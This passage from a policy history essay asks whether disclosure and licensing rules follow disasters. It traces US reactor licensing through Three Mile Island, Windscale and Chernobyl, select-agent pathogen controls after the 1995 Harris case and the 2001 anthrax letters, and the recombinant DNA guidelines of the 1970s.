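His estimate of who gained is also open to doubt. On 16 June 1933, three weeks after the Securities Act, the Banking Act separated commercial from investment banking, which forced National City out of underwriting and led J.P. Morgan to give it up. Either law could therefore have caused a shift in market share after 1933. The waiting period also did not have to stop banks from seeking buyers. In 1954 Congress allowed them to do so as soon as they had filed, though they still could not complete a sale until the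 registration took effect.

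## Was reactor licensing in place before Three Mile Island?

American law had required safety reviews of private reactors for almost 25 years when a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted on 28 March 1979. A power company had to submit a safety analysis before it could build a reactor, and a fuller one before it could load fuel. Congress required the government's permission at both stages, whereas for shares it had required only disclosure, because officials could not tell in advance which businesses would fail. The accident did not create reactor licensing, although in *Three Mile Island* (2004) the historian J. Samuel Walker calls it the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation.

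### Trials on paper

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which President Truman signed a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, made nuclear technology a government monopoly. A new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), controlled all fissionable material and every reactor. Congress had mainly debated whether soldiers or civilians should run the agency. The act did not allow private reactors, so it had no provisions for licensing them.

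The AEC nevertheless began to review its own reactors. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, trace the practice to a committee of experts set up in June 1947 under the physicist Edward Teller. Other industries had learned from their accidents, but Teller thought that one reactor accident could endanger a whole city, so "the trials had to be on paper". The committee asked designers to describe the worst accident they could imagine and show that their safety equipment would prevent it. If its members could think of a worse one, they judged the analysis inadequate. An engineer on the committee told Teller that safeguards should be based on experience rather than theory.

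By 1948 the committee also had a formula for how far to keep people from a reactor, R = 0.01√P, where R is the radius in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The committee assumed an accident in which half of the radioactive fission products escaped, and accepted that a person at the boundary might receive 300 roentgens, a very severe dose. A 10-megawatt reactor needed a radius of one mile. A reactor generating 1,000 megawatts of electricity, and about three times as much heat, would have needed 17 miles. Utilities wanted plants near their customers, so designers came to rely on strong containment buildings rather than distance.

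From 1951 the AEC required a written hazards report on each planned reactor. The contractor had to describe the design and the site, list the known dangers with supporting calculations, and estimate the damage if the reactor failed. This was much like pre-market disclosure, except that the government owned the reactors and was the only reader of the reports.

### The two-step licence of 1954

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute the change mostly to Cold War fears among officials that Britain or the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian nuclear power. The act required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it, while the agency went on making weapons.

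Congress took the two-step procedure from the Federal Communications Act of 1934:

1. To get a construction permit, a company submitted a hazards report modelled on the one the AEC required for its own reactors. The agency's staff and its outside experts, by then called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed the report, and the commissioners decided.
2. To get an operating licence, the company had to show that it had built the plant as agreed and that the plant met the safety requirements. Only then could it load fuel.

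Under the 1938 drug act, a firm could market a new drug if the government did not object within sixty days, but the reactor law had no such default.

At the first step, a company could get a conditional permit without supplying all the technical information, as long as there was "reasonable assurance" that it could build the plant without undue risk and would supply the rest later. In 1956 the AEC's general manager expected to issue this kind of permit for every demonstration power reactor. The agency had few fixed standards, because designs were changing quickly and hardly any power reactors had run. By the second step, a company would also have spent most of the money, which made refusal more costly.

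### Did a disaster come first?

There were no private power reactors before the 1954 act, so no accident at one could have prompted it. The most serious reactor accident up to then, at Chalk River in Canada in December 1952, melted part of a research reactor's core but killed nobody. In 1955 the AEC's general counsel boasted of the agency's "extraordinary reactor safety record".

Hiroshima explains the secrecy and state monopoly around atomic energy better than it explains the safety review of reactors. It could be argued that Hiroshima was the disaster behind the review, since Americans had read in detail what the bomb did to the city and many associated anything atomic with it. But Teller's committee was worried about radioactive material escaping from a damaged reactor, a danger it had identified by calculation.

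State ownership probably mattered more. In 1954 the government was letting companies into a field that had been closed to them, so nobody lost an existing right. Drug makers, by contrast, had factories in many congressional districts when they fought the food and drug bill in the 1930s. Reactor licensing counts as a rule adopted without a prior disaster in its industry, though under conditions few other technologies have shared.

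Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, give a general reason for regulating such technologies early. People usually improve complicated policies by trial and error, but that works badly when a single mistake can harm a great many people or cause irreversible damage, and when the evidence takes decades to appear.

### The reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor, which they planned to name after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was a fast breeder, designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses. The AEC had a small experimental breeder in Idaho, and part of its core had melted during a test two months earlier. The operator had misunderstood a signal and used the slower of two shutdown methods.

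On 6 June the AEC's safety advisers wrote that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. They asked for a programme of experiments, and some members wanted a prototype built somewhere remote first. Harvey Brooks, who led their review, warned that new designs always produced surprises, some in apparently trivial details.

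The conclusions of the advisers' letter became public by accident. On 28 June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he would attend the ground-breaking on 8 August, although his agency had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the conclusions into the record to support a request for research money. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, asked for the full letter. The agency offered it on condition that his committee keep it confidential, and Anderson sent it back. Michigan's governor also asked for the letter, and the AEC refused.

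AEC officials favored secrecy because they thought that experts would be less candid if their advice became public, and that the letter would mislead anyone who had not followed the negotiations. The company had since promised many of the tests the advisers wanted. But under the procedure the AEC had chosen, outsiders, including people living near the site, could ask for a hearing only after the agency had issued the permit.

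On 1 August the commissioners approved a "conditional" permit by three votes to one, with Murray opposed. Harold Vance, one of the majority, admitted they would not ordinarily issue a permit until they were satisfied about safety, but said waiting might delay an important programme. Anderson accused the agency of "star chamber" proceedings. Three labour unions, including the United Automobile Workers, demanded a hearing. Their motives were partly political, since 1956 was an election year and the unions wanted the government to build power reactors itself. The AEC released the letter in October.

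The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961, and the reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966 some of its fuel melted after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. Nobody was hurt, but Brooks had warned about this kind of surprise.

### The worst case, in figures

Private companies also wanted insurance, because a large accident could bankrupt any of them. Insurers who studied the AEC's records in 1955 found a greater potential for catastrophe than in any other industry. They insisted that a strong safety committee keep reviewing reactors. Private insurers eventually offered about $60 million of cover per reactor, four times the most they had ever offered any other industry. Anderson and Representative Melvin Price proposed that the government add $500 million.

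To find out what that money might have to cover, Anderson asked the AEC for a study of reactor accidents. Brookhaven National Laboratory produced the report, WASH-740, which appeared in March 1957. It assumed a reactor generating 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, about thirty miles from a major city, that had run for 180 days. In the worst case, half of the fission products escaped into the air. This would kill between zero and 3,400 people, injure up to 43,000 and cause between $500,000 and $7 billion in property damage, depending mainly on the weather. The proposed insurance of $560 million would have covered less than a tenth of the highest damage estimate.

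The probability of such an accident was much harder to estimate. Some experts thought it was unknowable, and those willing to guess put the chance of a major release at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. The report took the most pessimistic figure and assumed 100 reactors, which gives one accident every thousand years. At 3,000 deaths per accident, the average would be three deaths a year, and an American's annual risk would be about one in 50 million, compared with one in 5,000 for car accidents. The report warned that the experts' guesses had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

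WASH-740 is an unusual disclosure because no accident forced it and the government agency that published it was promoting the industry. The report, which estimated thousands of deaths, came out before the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station began operating.

### The amendments of 1957

Anderson then added his reforms to the insurance bill, which the AEC and the industry badly wanted. General Electric had said it would stop work on a plant in Illinois without the insurance. The reforms gave the safety advisers a permanent place in the law, required them to review every application for a power or test reactor, and made their reports public. The AEC also had to hold a public hearing on each application.

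The agency had tried to avoid these requirements by beginning, in December 1956, to publish its staff's analysis of each proposed permit and to allow time for outsiders to request a hearing. Its general counsel thought compulsory hearings would be slow and hard to repeal. The commissioners nevertheless accepted Anderson's amendments to avoid losing the insurance. The House had trouble keeping a quorum for the debate and passed the bill by voice vote. President Eisenhower signed it on 2 September 1957, thirteen months after the AEC issued the Fermi permit.

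Companies already had to disclose reactor hazards to the government. The amendments gave the public a right to see the expert reviews, and the main cause of the amendments was a scandal over concealment. The small meltdown in Idaho contributed indirectly, because it was one of the advisers' reasons for doubt.

### Three Mile Island

Critics had long complained that the AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and in 1974 Congress split it up. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over reactor licensing and safety regulation in January 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

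The accident began at about 4 a.m., when a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The control-room instruments did not show this clearly, and the operators sharply reduced the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted. The company did not declare an emergency until almost 7 a.m. The NRC's regional office, which had only an answering service overnight, learned of it at about 7:45.

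It took the NRC much longer to understand the accident. Two days after it began, its officials near Washington recommended an evacuation because they had misinterpreted a radiation reading taken directly above the plant. The governor instead advised pregnant women and young children to leave. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, then began to worry that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might explode, but his staff established the next day that the vessel held too little oxygen for that. About 144,000 people left the area over five days. Researchers did not learn how much of the core had melted until years later.

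The containment building held. Walker and Wellock report that the reactor contained 66 million curies of radioactive iodine and that less than 20 curies escaped. According to Morone and Woodhouse, the average dose to people within fifty miles was less than 1 percent of what they receive from natural sources in a year. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports no detectable effects on health. The accident was a disaster mainly for the plant's owner, which lost a nearly new reactor.

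A commission appointed by President Carter and led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, reported in October 1979. It found that the operators' training had met the NRC's rules but that the rules were "shallow", according to Time's *Energy*. It also found that the NRC often licensed plants while safety questions were still open. The damaged reactor at Three Mile Island, licensed thirteen months before the accident, was one of those plants. But the commission valued the outside review that Anderson had written into law, and its *Commission Recommendations* called for the safety advisers to have a stronger role while remaining part-time to protect their independence.

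Regulators and companies had expected a serious loss of coolant to begin with a large pipe break, so they had paid too little attention to small failures made worse by operators. This was a bigger problem than incomplete filings. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had already stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators also reduced the emergency cooling, but nobody had made sure that operators at other plants learned from it.

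The changes that followed therefore dealt mostly with plants already running. The NRC made many of them through its own rules, while a proposal in Congress to halt new construction permits failed.

| Change after the accident | What it involves | Kind of duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt notification | Plants must tell the NRC immediately about serious events | Incident reporting |
| Review of operating data | A new NRC office studied reports from all plants | Use of incident reports |
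| Emergency plans | Companies and local authorities plan how to protect people nearby | Pre-market disclosure and approval for new plants; a continuing duty for existing ones |
| Operator training | Stricter tests and more practice on simulators | Approval, but of operators |
| Resident inspectors | At least two NRC inspectors at every site | Continuing inspection |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | The industry inspects its own plants | No legal duty |

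The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* lists immediate notification among the major changes in the agency's history. This change most directly addressed the four-hour delay in reporting the accident. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, an industry account, reports that nuclear companies set up their inspection institute within nine months of the accident. The Kemeny Commission had urged the industry to write its own standards of excellence.

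Only the emergency plans added much to what a company had to show before starting a new plant. The need for these plans also gave local governments considerable power. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, refused to take part in planning an evacuation around the new Shoreham plant on Long Island, which never entered commercial service. Cases like this made the two-step licence look risky to investors, because a company could finish a reactor and then be unable to run it. In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined licence for construction and operation as an alternative, saying it aimed to make the process more efficient and predictable.

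Roush (1994), in *Catastrophe and Control*, argues that accidents reveal information even when the law does not require disclosure. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl showed how the plants worked and who controlled them, and citizens used that knowledge to demand changes. This helps explain why Three Mile Island affected public opinion so much despite causing so little physical harm. One survey found, for the first time, that more Americans opposed building new reactors than supported it.

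### Windscale and Chernobyl

Britain introduced reactor licensing after an accident. On 10 October 1957 a fire broke out at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, in a reactor that made plutonium for nuclear weapons. Radioactive iodine spread over the surrounding farmland, and the government banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept the full inquiry report secret.

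Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act in 1959, less than two years after the Windscale fire. It required companies and the state electricity boards to get a licence before they could use a site for a reactor, and the government set up an inspectorate to enforce it. But the act exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran Windscale, so it would not have applied to the reactor that burned. Britain had also started building civilian power stations before the fire and would probably have needed some law for them anyway. The fire may have brought the act forward, but the exemption makes the act a poor example of a rule designed to prevent a repeat of an accident.

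Chernobyl led to a more direct response. On 26 April 1986, operators at the Soviet plant lost control of a reactor during a test for which they had turned off its safety systems. The reactor exploded, and it had no containment building to hold in the radioactive material. The Soviet government took two days to acknowledge the accident and gave a full account only in late August, at a meeting in Vienna. On 26 September, governments adopted one convention on early notification of nuclear accidents and another on assistance to countries that suffer them.

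They could move that fast because of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Soviet Union had worked with its staff for decades, so nobody had to persuade Cold War opponents to join a new body. In 1984 and 1985 the agency had also published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance and on warning neighbouring countries, which the government experts who met that summer could turn into binding text. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a far more complicated treaty, took nine years to negotiate.

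The weaker response to Fukushima showed that an existing agency does not guarantee a treaty. The Chernobyl conventions deal with accidents and do not require anyone to disclose a reactor's hazards before starting it. In 1994, governments adopted a separate convention under which they report regularly on the safety of their nuclear plants.

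## What did the 2001 anthrax letters add to the control of pathogens?

Pathogens are easier to hide than nuclear reactors. In May 1995, police found three vials of plague bacteria in the glove compartment of a car belonging to Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio member of the white-supremacist group Aryan Nations. Harris had ordered the freeze-dried bacteria by mail from the American Type Culture Collection in Maryland, the world's largest store of microorganisms. The company became suspicious when he telephoned to ask about the delivery. An Ohio health official thought the immediate danger "was probably minimal", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail*.

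Burnham (1999), in *Threat of Bioterrorism in America*, explained to Congress on behalf of the FBI that Harris had broken no law by possessing the bacteria. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud because he had fraudulently used a laboratory registration number to order them. He pleaded guilty and received 18 months' probation (The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*).

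### The 1996 rule on transfers

*Bioterrorism*, a short official history by the Federal Select Agent Program, credits the Harris case with prompting the first American controls on who could obtain dangerous pathogens. Congress included them in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of April 1996, less than a year after his arrest. Harris's plague bacteria had hurt nobody. But the act was largely a response to the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, which killed 168 people, and the urgency after that attack helped the pathogen controls pass.

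The act required the health department to list the most dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. The department's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wrote the regulations, which took effect on 15 April 1997. Laboratories had to register before sending or receiving a listed "select agent", such as the bacteria that cause anthrax or plague. They had to supply a floor plan and describe their work, their procedures and how they would restrict access. This was pre-market disclosure with an element of approval, because the CDC could refuse registration.

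A laboratory that already had anthrax bacteria and never shipped them did not have to tell anyone, and neither did someone who grew a pathogen from a natural source. A House subcommittee examined these gaps in May 1999. The hearing record, the House Commerce Committee's *The Threat of Bioterrorism in America* (1999), shows how little the government knew. About 120 facilities had registered, though officials had expected 200 to 300. The CDC had inspected roughly a dozen and ordered one to stop work on a dangerous agent. The subcommittee's chairman, Fred Upton, complained that policy in this area had been "one of reaction to bad events".

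The FBI wanted to be able to act earlier. In one of the cases Burnham described, Canadian customs officers searched Thomas Lavy's car and found guns, $98,000 in cash and a container of the poison ricin. They took the ricin and let him go. Under American law, having it was a crime only if prosecutors could prove that he meant to use it as a weapon.

By then the Clinton administration had proposed making it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose, or to hold a listed agent without registering. The plan met resistance before it reached Congress. Representative Bart Stupak said that the CDC did not want to police laboratories whose cooperation it needed, and that someone had removed the agency's objections from its testimony the day before the hearing. He also feared that researchers would abandon useful work if the rules became too burdensome. Congress did not pass the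 proposal. Kellman (2001), in a law review volume for 2000–2001, discussed licensing the possession of pathogens, so the idea was also circulating among lawyers before the letters.

### The letters

Within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, somebody mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Between 4 October and 20 November, 22 people developed anthrax and five of them died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). Some victims were postal workers who had handled the mail.

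On 6 November 2001, Senator Dianne Feinstein asked an FBI official, James Caruso, how many American laboratories handled anthrax. "We do not know that at this time," he replied. James Reynolds of the Justice Department partly corrected him, explaining that the 1996 rule had produced records of shipments between laboratories and that investigators were already using them. They lacked information about laboratories that had the bacteria but had not shipped or received any since the rule took effect (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Germs, Toxins and Terror*, 2002).

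Congress had by then passed one new control, in the USA PATRIOT Act of 26 October 2001. The act made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by a peaceful purpose. It also barred "restricted persons", including people with felony convictions and people in the country illegally, from possessing listed agents. The act became law 22 days after the first anthrax diagnosis, but it passed quickly mainly because of the 11 September attacks. Its pathogen clauses closely followed the 1999 proposal and required no disclosure.

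The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which President Bush signed on 12 June 2002, required registration for possession of dangerous pathogens. Senators Bill Frist and Edward Kennedy had introduced a bill on 15 November 2001, and the House passed its own on 12 December, a day after its introduction, by 418 votes to 2. Only one member of Congress voted against the final text (Congressional Research Service, 2002). The act took 251 days to become law after the first anthrax diagnosis, almost exactly as long as the 1938 drug law took after the first reports of the elixir deaths. Most of the 2002 act's money went to purposes other than registration, including $509 million for smallpox vaccine in its first year.

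| Subject | Rule of 1996 | Administration's proposal, 1999 | Law after June 2002 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shipping listed agents | Sender and recipient register | Kept | Kept |
| Possessing listed agents | No duty to tell anyone | Registration | Registration |
| Possession without a peaceful purpose | Legal unless meant as a weapon | Crime | Crime, since October 2001 |
| Laboratory staff | No federal background check | Some form of check | Attorney General checks each name |
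| Strain and source of the agent | Not recorded for laboratories that shipped nothing | Not in the outline | Declared if known |
| Theft or loss | No duty to report | Not in the outline | Prompt report required |

This comparison suggests that the letters mostly won votes for a plan that was more than two years old. The clause on strains is the best evidence that they also changed the plan's content. Investigators had struggled to identify which laboratory's bacteria matched the spores in the envelopes. According to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, the conference report on the act explained that the new database should let officials distinguish strains and trace an agent used in an attack.

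Feinstein had wanted to allow only certified laboratories to possess the listed agents, but the final law let private individuals apply to register.

### The select agent programme

The health department regulates agents that threaten people, and the agriculture department regulates those that threaten crops and livestock. They share responsibility for agents that threaten both. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a listed agent must register and show a lawful purpose. Under the U.S. Congress' *107th Congress Public Law 188*, the text of the 2002 act, the system works as follows:

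- The registrant declares which agents it has, where it keeps them and, if it knows, their characteristics and source.
- It gives the government the names of everyone who needs access, and submits them again at least every five years.
- The Attorney General checks the names against criminal, immigration and national security databases. The laboratory must deny access to restricted persons, and the health secretary may also exclude people whom the authorities reasonably suspect of terrorism or of working for a foreign power.
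- The registrant must take security measures in proportion to the danger of the agent, and report any theft, loss or release.
- The government may inspect, and can impose civil penalties of up to $500,000. Possessing a listed agent without registering carries up to five years in prison.

Clinical laboratories that find a listed agent in a patient's sample are exempt if they report the agent and then destroy or transfer it, so an ordinary hospital does not have to register in advance for an infection it cannot predict.

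The system is closer to pre-market approval than to disclosure, since nobody may start work with a listed agent until the government has accepted the registration. The public learns very little from it. Congress exempted the database, and reports of theft or release, from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, because a list of laboratories with anthrax would help a thief. But neighbours and local officials cannot plan for an accident involving pathogens they do not know about, an objection that Representative Gene Green of Houston had raised in 1999.

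To carry out the law, the government had to find every holder of select agents. In the summer of 2002 it prepared to send forms to about 190,000 facilities, according to *Required Notification of Possession/Non-Possession of Select Agents Deadline* (2002), a notice from BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association. The CDC's programme had nine authorised staff positions in 2001, and its officials expected up to ten times as much work. Even under the old rule, GAO found serious weaknesses in how the agency inspected laboratories and tracked shipments. The *Interagency Summary Report on Security Controls Over Biological Agents* reviewed 27 reports by inspectors general across the government, who found faults in laboratories' security policies and procedures in 25 of them.

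### Britain's act of December 2001

Britain acted sooner, although none of the anthrax cases occurred there. Its Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act became law on 14 December 2001, 71 days after the first American diagnosis. Anyone in charge of premises had to notify the Home Secretary before keeping or using a listed pathogen or toxin there, and those who already held one had a month to report it. Police could demand the names of people with access. The Home Secretary could order better security, exclude an individual or require the laboratory to dispose of the material.

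Like the PATRIOT Act, the bill was mainly a response to 11 September. It also built on a rule, in force since 1981, that required British laboratories to notify the safety authorities before working with the most dangerous pathogens. That rule followed the death from smallpox in 1978 of a medical photographer in Birmingham, who had worked above a university laboratory that kept the virus. The 2001 act added protection against theft and misuse to a system designed to prevent accidental infection.

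### Would registration have stopped the sender?

Congress passed the 2002 act without knowing who had sent the letters. At the November hearing, Caruso said he did not believe the anthrax had been stolen or misplaced from a registered American laboratory (VOA's *US Officials Give Grim Assessment Of Success In Anthrax Probe* (2001)). The FBI later concluded that the sender was an insider. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) set out the case against Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory in Maryland, who had killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. Investigators believed the spores derived from a flask in his care.

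The National Research Council reviewed the laboratory evidence and judged that it could not by itself establish where the bacteria came from. Sheridan (2011), in *Science review casts doubt on 2001 anthrax case*, reported this as weakening the government's conclusion. But the review did not clear Ivins, because it covered only the science, and the government's case also relied on other evidence, such as his unusual hours alone in the laboratory at night.

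If Ivins sent the letters, as the FBI concluded, the main provisions of the 2002 act would probably not have stopped him. He worked in a government laboratory with a lawful reason to keep anthrax, and a database search for convictions or links to terrorism would have been unlikely to exclude him. Registration would have helped afterwards, because investigators would have had a list of laboratories and strains from the start. If the spores instead came from an unregistered private collection, the ban on unregistered possession would be much more relevant to the attack.

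The government addressed the insider problem later and without a new statute. President Obama ordered a review of pathogen security in July 2010, five months after the Justice Department closed the case. Regulations issued in October 2012, eleven years after the letters, required laboratories to assess whether staff were suitable before letting them work with the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, and to keep watching them for warning signs. These rules address the kind of crime the FBI described more directly than anything Congress passed in 2002.

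### Scares without deaths

In 2011 two research groups with American government funding made the H5N1 bird-flu virus able to pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led the group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one in Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from one person to another. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations might start a pandemic, but critics feared that an accident, or somebody copying the method, could cause one.

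The select agent programme already covered H5N1, but it mainly controlled who had a pathogen and how securely they kept it. Scientists could change what a pathogen did without the programme's permission, except in a few restricted experiments, such as making a listed agent resistant to the drugs that treat it. The government's biosecurity advisers saw the two studies only after the researchers submitted them to journals. In December 2011 the advisers asked the journals to leave out key details, then reversed their position in March 2012 after seeing revised versions. The Dutch government used existing rules on technology with military uses to make Fouchier get an export licence before publishing.

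On 29 March 2012 the American government told its funding agencies to review projects that used any of 15 agents or toxins in any of seven kinds of risky experiment. An agency could require changes or withdraw the money. A companion policy of 2014 required universities and other institutions to look for such projects themselves.

Several laboratory failures also became public in 2014. In June the CDC potentially exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax because one of its laboratories had not properly killed the bacteria before passing them on. In July a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington. The CDC also disclosed that it had accidentally contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1 and shipped it to another laboratory. Nobody fell ill in these incidents. The CDC's part in them was awkward for the select agent programme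 because the agency both ran laboratories and helped to regulate them. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) called for stronger oversight of the programme.

In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals when spread through the air. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department replaced it with a requirement that a panel of officials review research likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen before the department funded it. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years, partly because funding agencies decided which proposals to send it.

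### Statutes and funding conditions

The deadly letters led to statutes, while the scares of 2011 and 2014 led to conditions on government funding. The Harris case, in which no one died, had already led to a statute before the letters, though the Oklahoma City bombing contributed to its passage. COVID-19 is harder to place. It killed millions of people, and whether it began with a laboratory accident or an infected animal remains in dispute. In December 2022, Congress responded with a statute that mostly regulated funding. It ordered a review of research policy and barred the health department from funding certain pathogen research in countries such as China.

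The number of deaths is therefore only part of the explanation. Officials could attach conditions to grants without asking Congress, as the National Institutes of Health had done for recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and most of the researchers depended on those grants. The problems also differed, since few scientists would defend an amateur's right to keep anthrax at home but many defended the flu experiments. It is also difficult to write a criminal law that separates a dangerous experiment from a useful one. There are too few cases to tell how much each factor mattered.

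Funding conditions do not apply to a private company that takes no federal money, and a president can rewrite them quickly. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy that combined the rules on risky experiments and enhanced pandemic pathogens, to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. Until the new policy was ready, they were to suspend federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. Under the order, violators could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. Trump also asked for a strategy on research without federal funding, including proposals for legislation where existing powers were inadequate. The 120-day deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement policy.

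The registration system has lasted longer. The agriculture department's regulations in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rulebook, still implemented the 2002 act in August 2026.

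## Which disclosure rules arose without a prior disaster?

Reactor licensing began before any private reactor existed. Kansas regulated share sales 18 years before the Wall Street crash. The federal trial registry of 1997 arose because patients were looking for trials to join. These cases refute the claim that every disclosure rule follows a disaster, but they do not show how common the exceptions are or what conditions produce them. Other possible exceptions are the rules on genetic engineering, embryo research, mergers and Antarctic expeditions and, more doubtfully, the American chemicals law of 1976.

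A rule that followed no disaster in its own field may still have been a response to a disaster in another. Hiroshima made people fear what physicists might do next, for example, and the crimes of Nazi doctors discredited eugenics. This explanation is worth considering when it names an event, and when the people who wrote the rule cited that event or wrote clauses that might have prevented it. Another test is whether other countries that remembered the same event made the same rule. But if any earlier harm in any field counts, no rule written since 1945 could be evidence against the claim that disasters are necessary, because all of them follow a world war.

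### Recombinant DNA in the United States

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later described the state of such research as a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted colleagues and put off that part of the experiment.

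Two years later Herbert Boyer told a conference about a much easier way of joining DNA from any two organisms, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines, and acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Scientists universally observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,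 1973-1980*.

In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume the work. On the third evening a panel of lawyers described how an injured laboratory worker might sue them, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might gain authority over their research. Fredrickson, who became director of NIH that year, writes that this made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement. The next morning they approved a provisional statement with four or five votes against, including that of James Watson, who had signed the moratorium letter. A day later NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

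The full guidelines followed in June 1976. They banned six kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of altered organisms, and sorted the rest by hazard. The riskier work required laboratories with air locks and other barriers, and bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. Researchers also needed NIH's approval before changing a project, which particularly annoyed them, according to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*.

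These were guidelines, not regulations, so they fit the definition of pre-market disclosure only loosely. NIH could impose them because it paid for most of the research. Other federal agencies adopted them, and companies followed them voluntarily (Grace 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*). After Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried in 1980 to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the approval he needed, NIH took away part of his funding.

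Several members of Congress wanted a law covering everyone. Morone and Woodhouse count 16 bills in 1977, while Fredrickson counts 12 in that Congress. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to license laboratories, inspect them and fine violators. None of the 16 bills reached the floor. Scientists and their organisations lobbied hard against them, and Kennedy stopped supporting his own.

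New evidence also weakened the case for a law. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion bacteria of the usual laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, and all the bacteria died within days. In another test, researchers tried to make a dangerous organism by inserting a virus's DNA into the bacteria, which they then gave to mice. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, and it did so less often than the virus alone would have. NIH relaxed its guidelines from January 1979, and by spring 1982 they no longer banned any category of experiment.

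Critics thought that biologists had hidden their disagreements once outsiders threatened to regulate them. Morone and Woodhouse accept that self-interest played some part, but they doubt that it explains the consensus. The Atomic Energy Commission likewise both funded and regulated nuclear research, yet nuclear experts quarrelled in public for years. Morone and Woodhouse think biologists agreed because they could test their fears in a laboratory, while nobody could safely cause enough reactor meltdowns to settle the argument about nuclear power.

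Earlier disasters and scandals elsewhere seem to explain the guidelines only in part. Pollack's remark shows that Hiroshima was on some scientists' minds, but that explains little about rules for gut bacteria. SV40 is a closer link. It had contaminated some of the polio vaccine given to millions of people, which researchers discovered only in the early 1960s. The recipients showed no sign of extra cancer, so this was at most a near miss. *Risk and regulatory culture* (Huzair, 2020) relays the historian Sheldon Krimsky's view that the environmental movement, Watergate and revelations of unethical medical experiments also shaped the debate. These influences help explain why outsiders demanded a say after 1975, but they explain less well why a few specialists stopped their own work in 1974.

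Fear of legislation and lawsuits seems to have pushed the scientists toward strict rules. At the conference's fiftieth anniversary, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the historian Luis Campos said that people remember it as a model of responsibility, as a needless disruption of research, or as a self-serving attempt to escape regulation. The first and last readings are compatible, since the scientists could sincerely fear an epidemic and also want to write the rules themselves. *Taking responsibility*, an article for the same anniversary, argues that this kind of self-government gave scientists autonomy for a while but eventually made the public distrust them.

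### Britain's duty to notify

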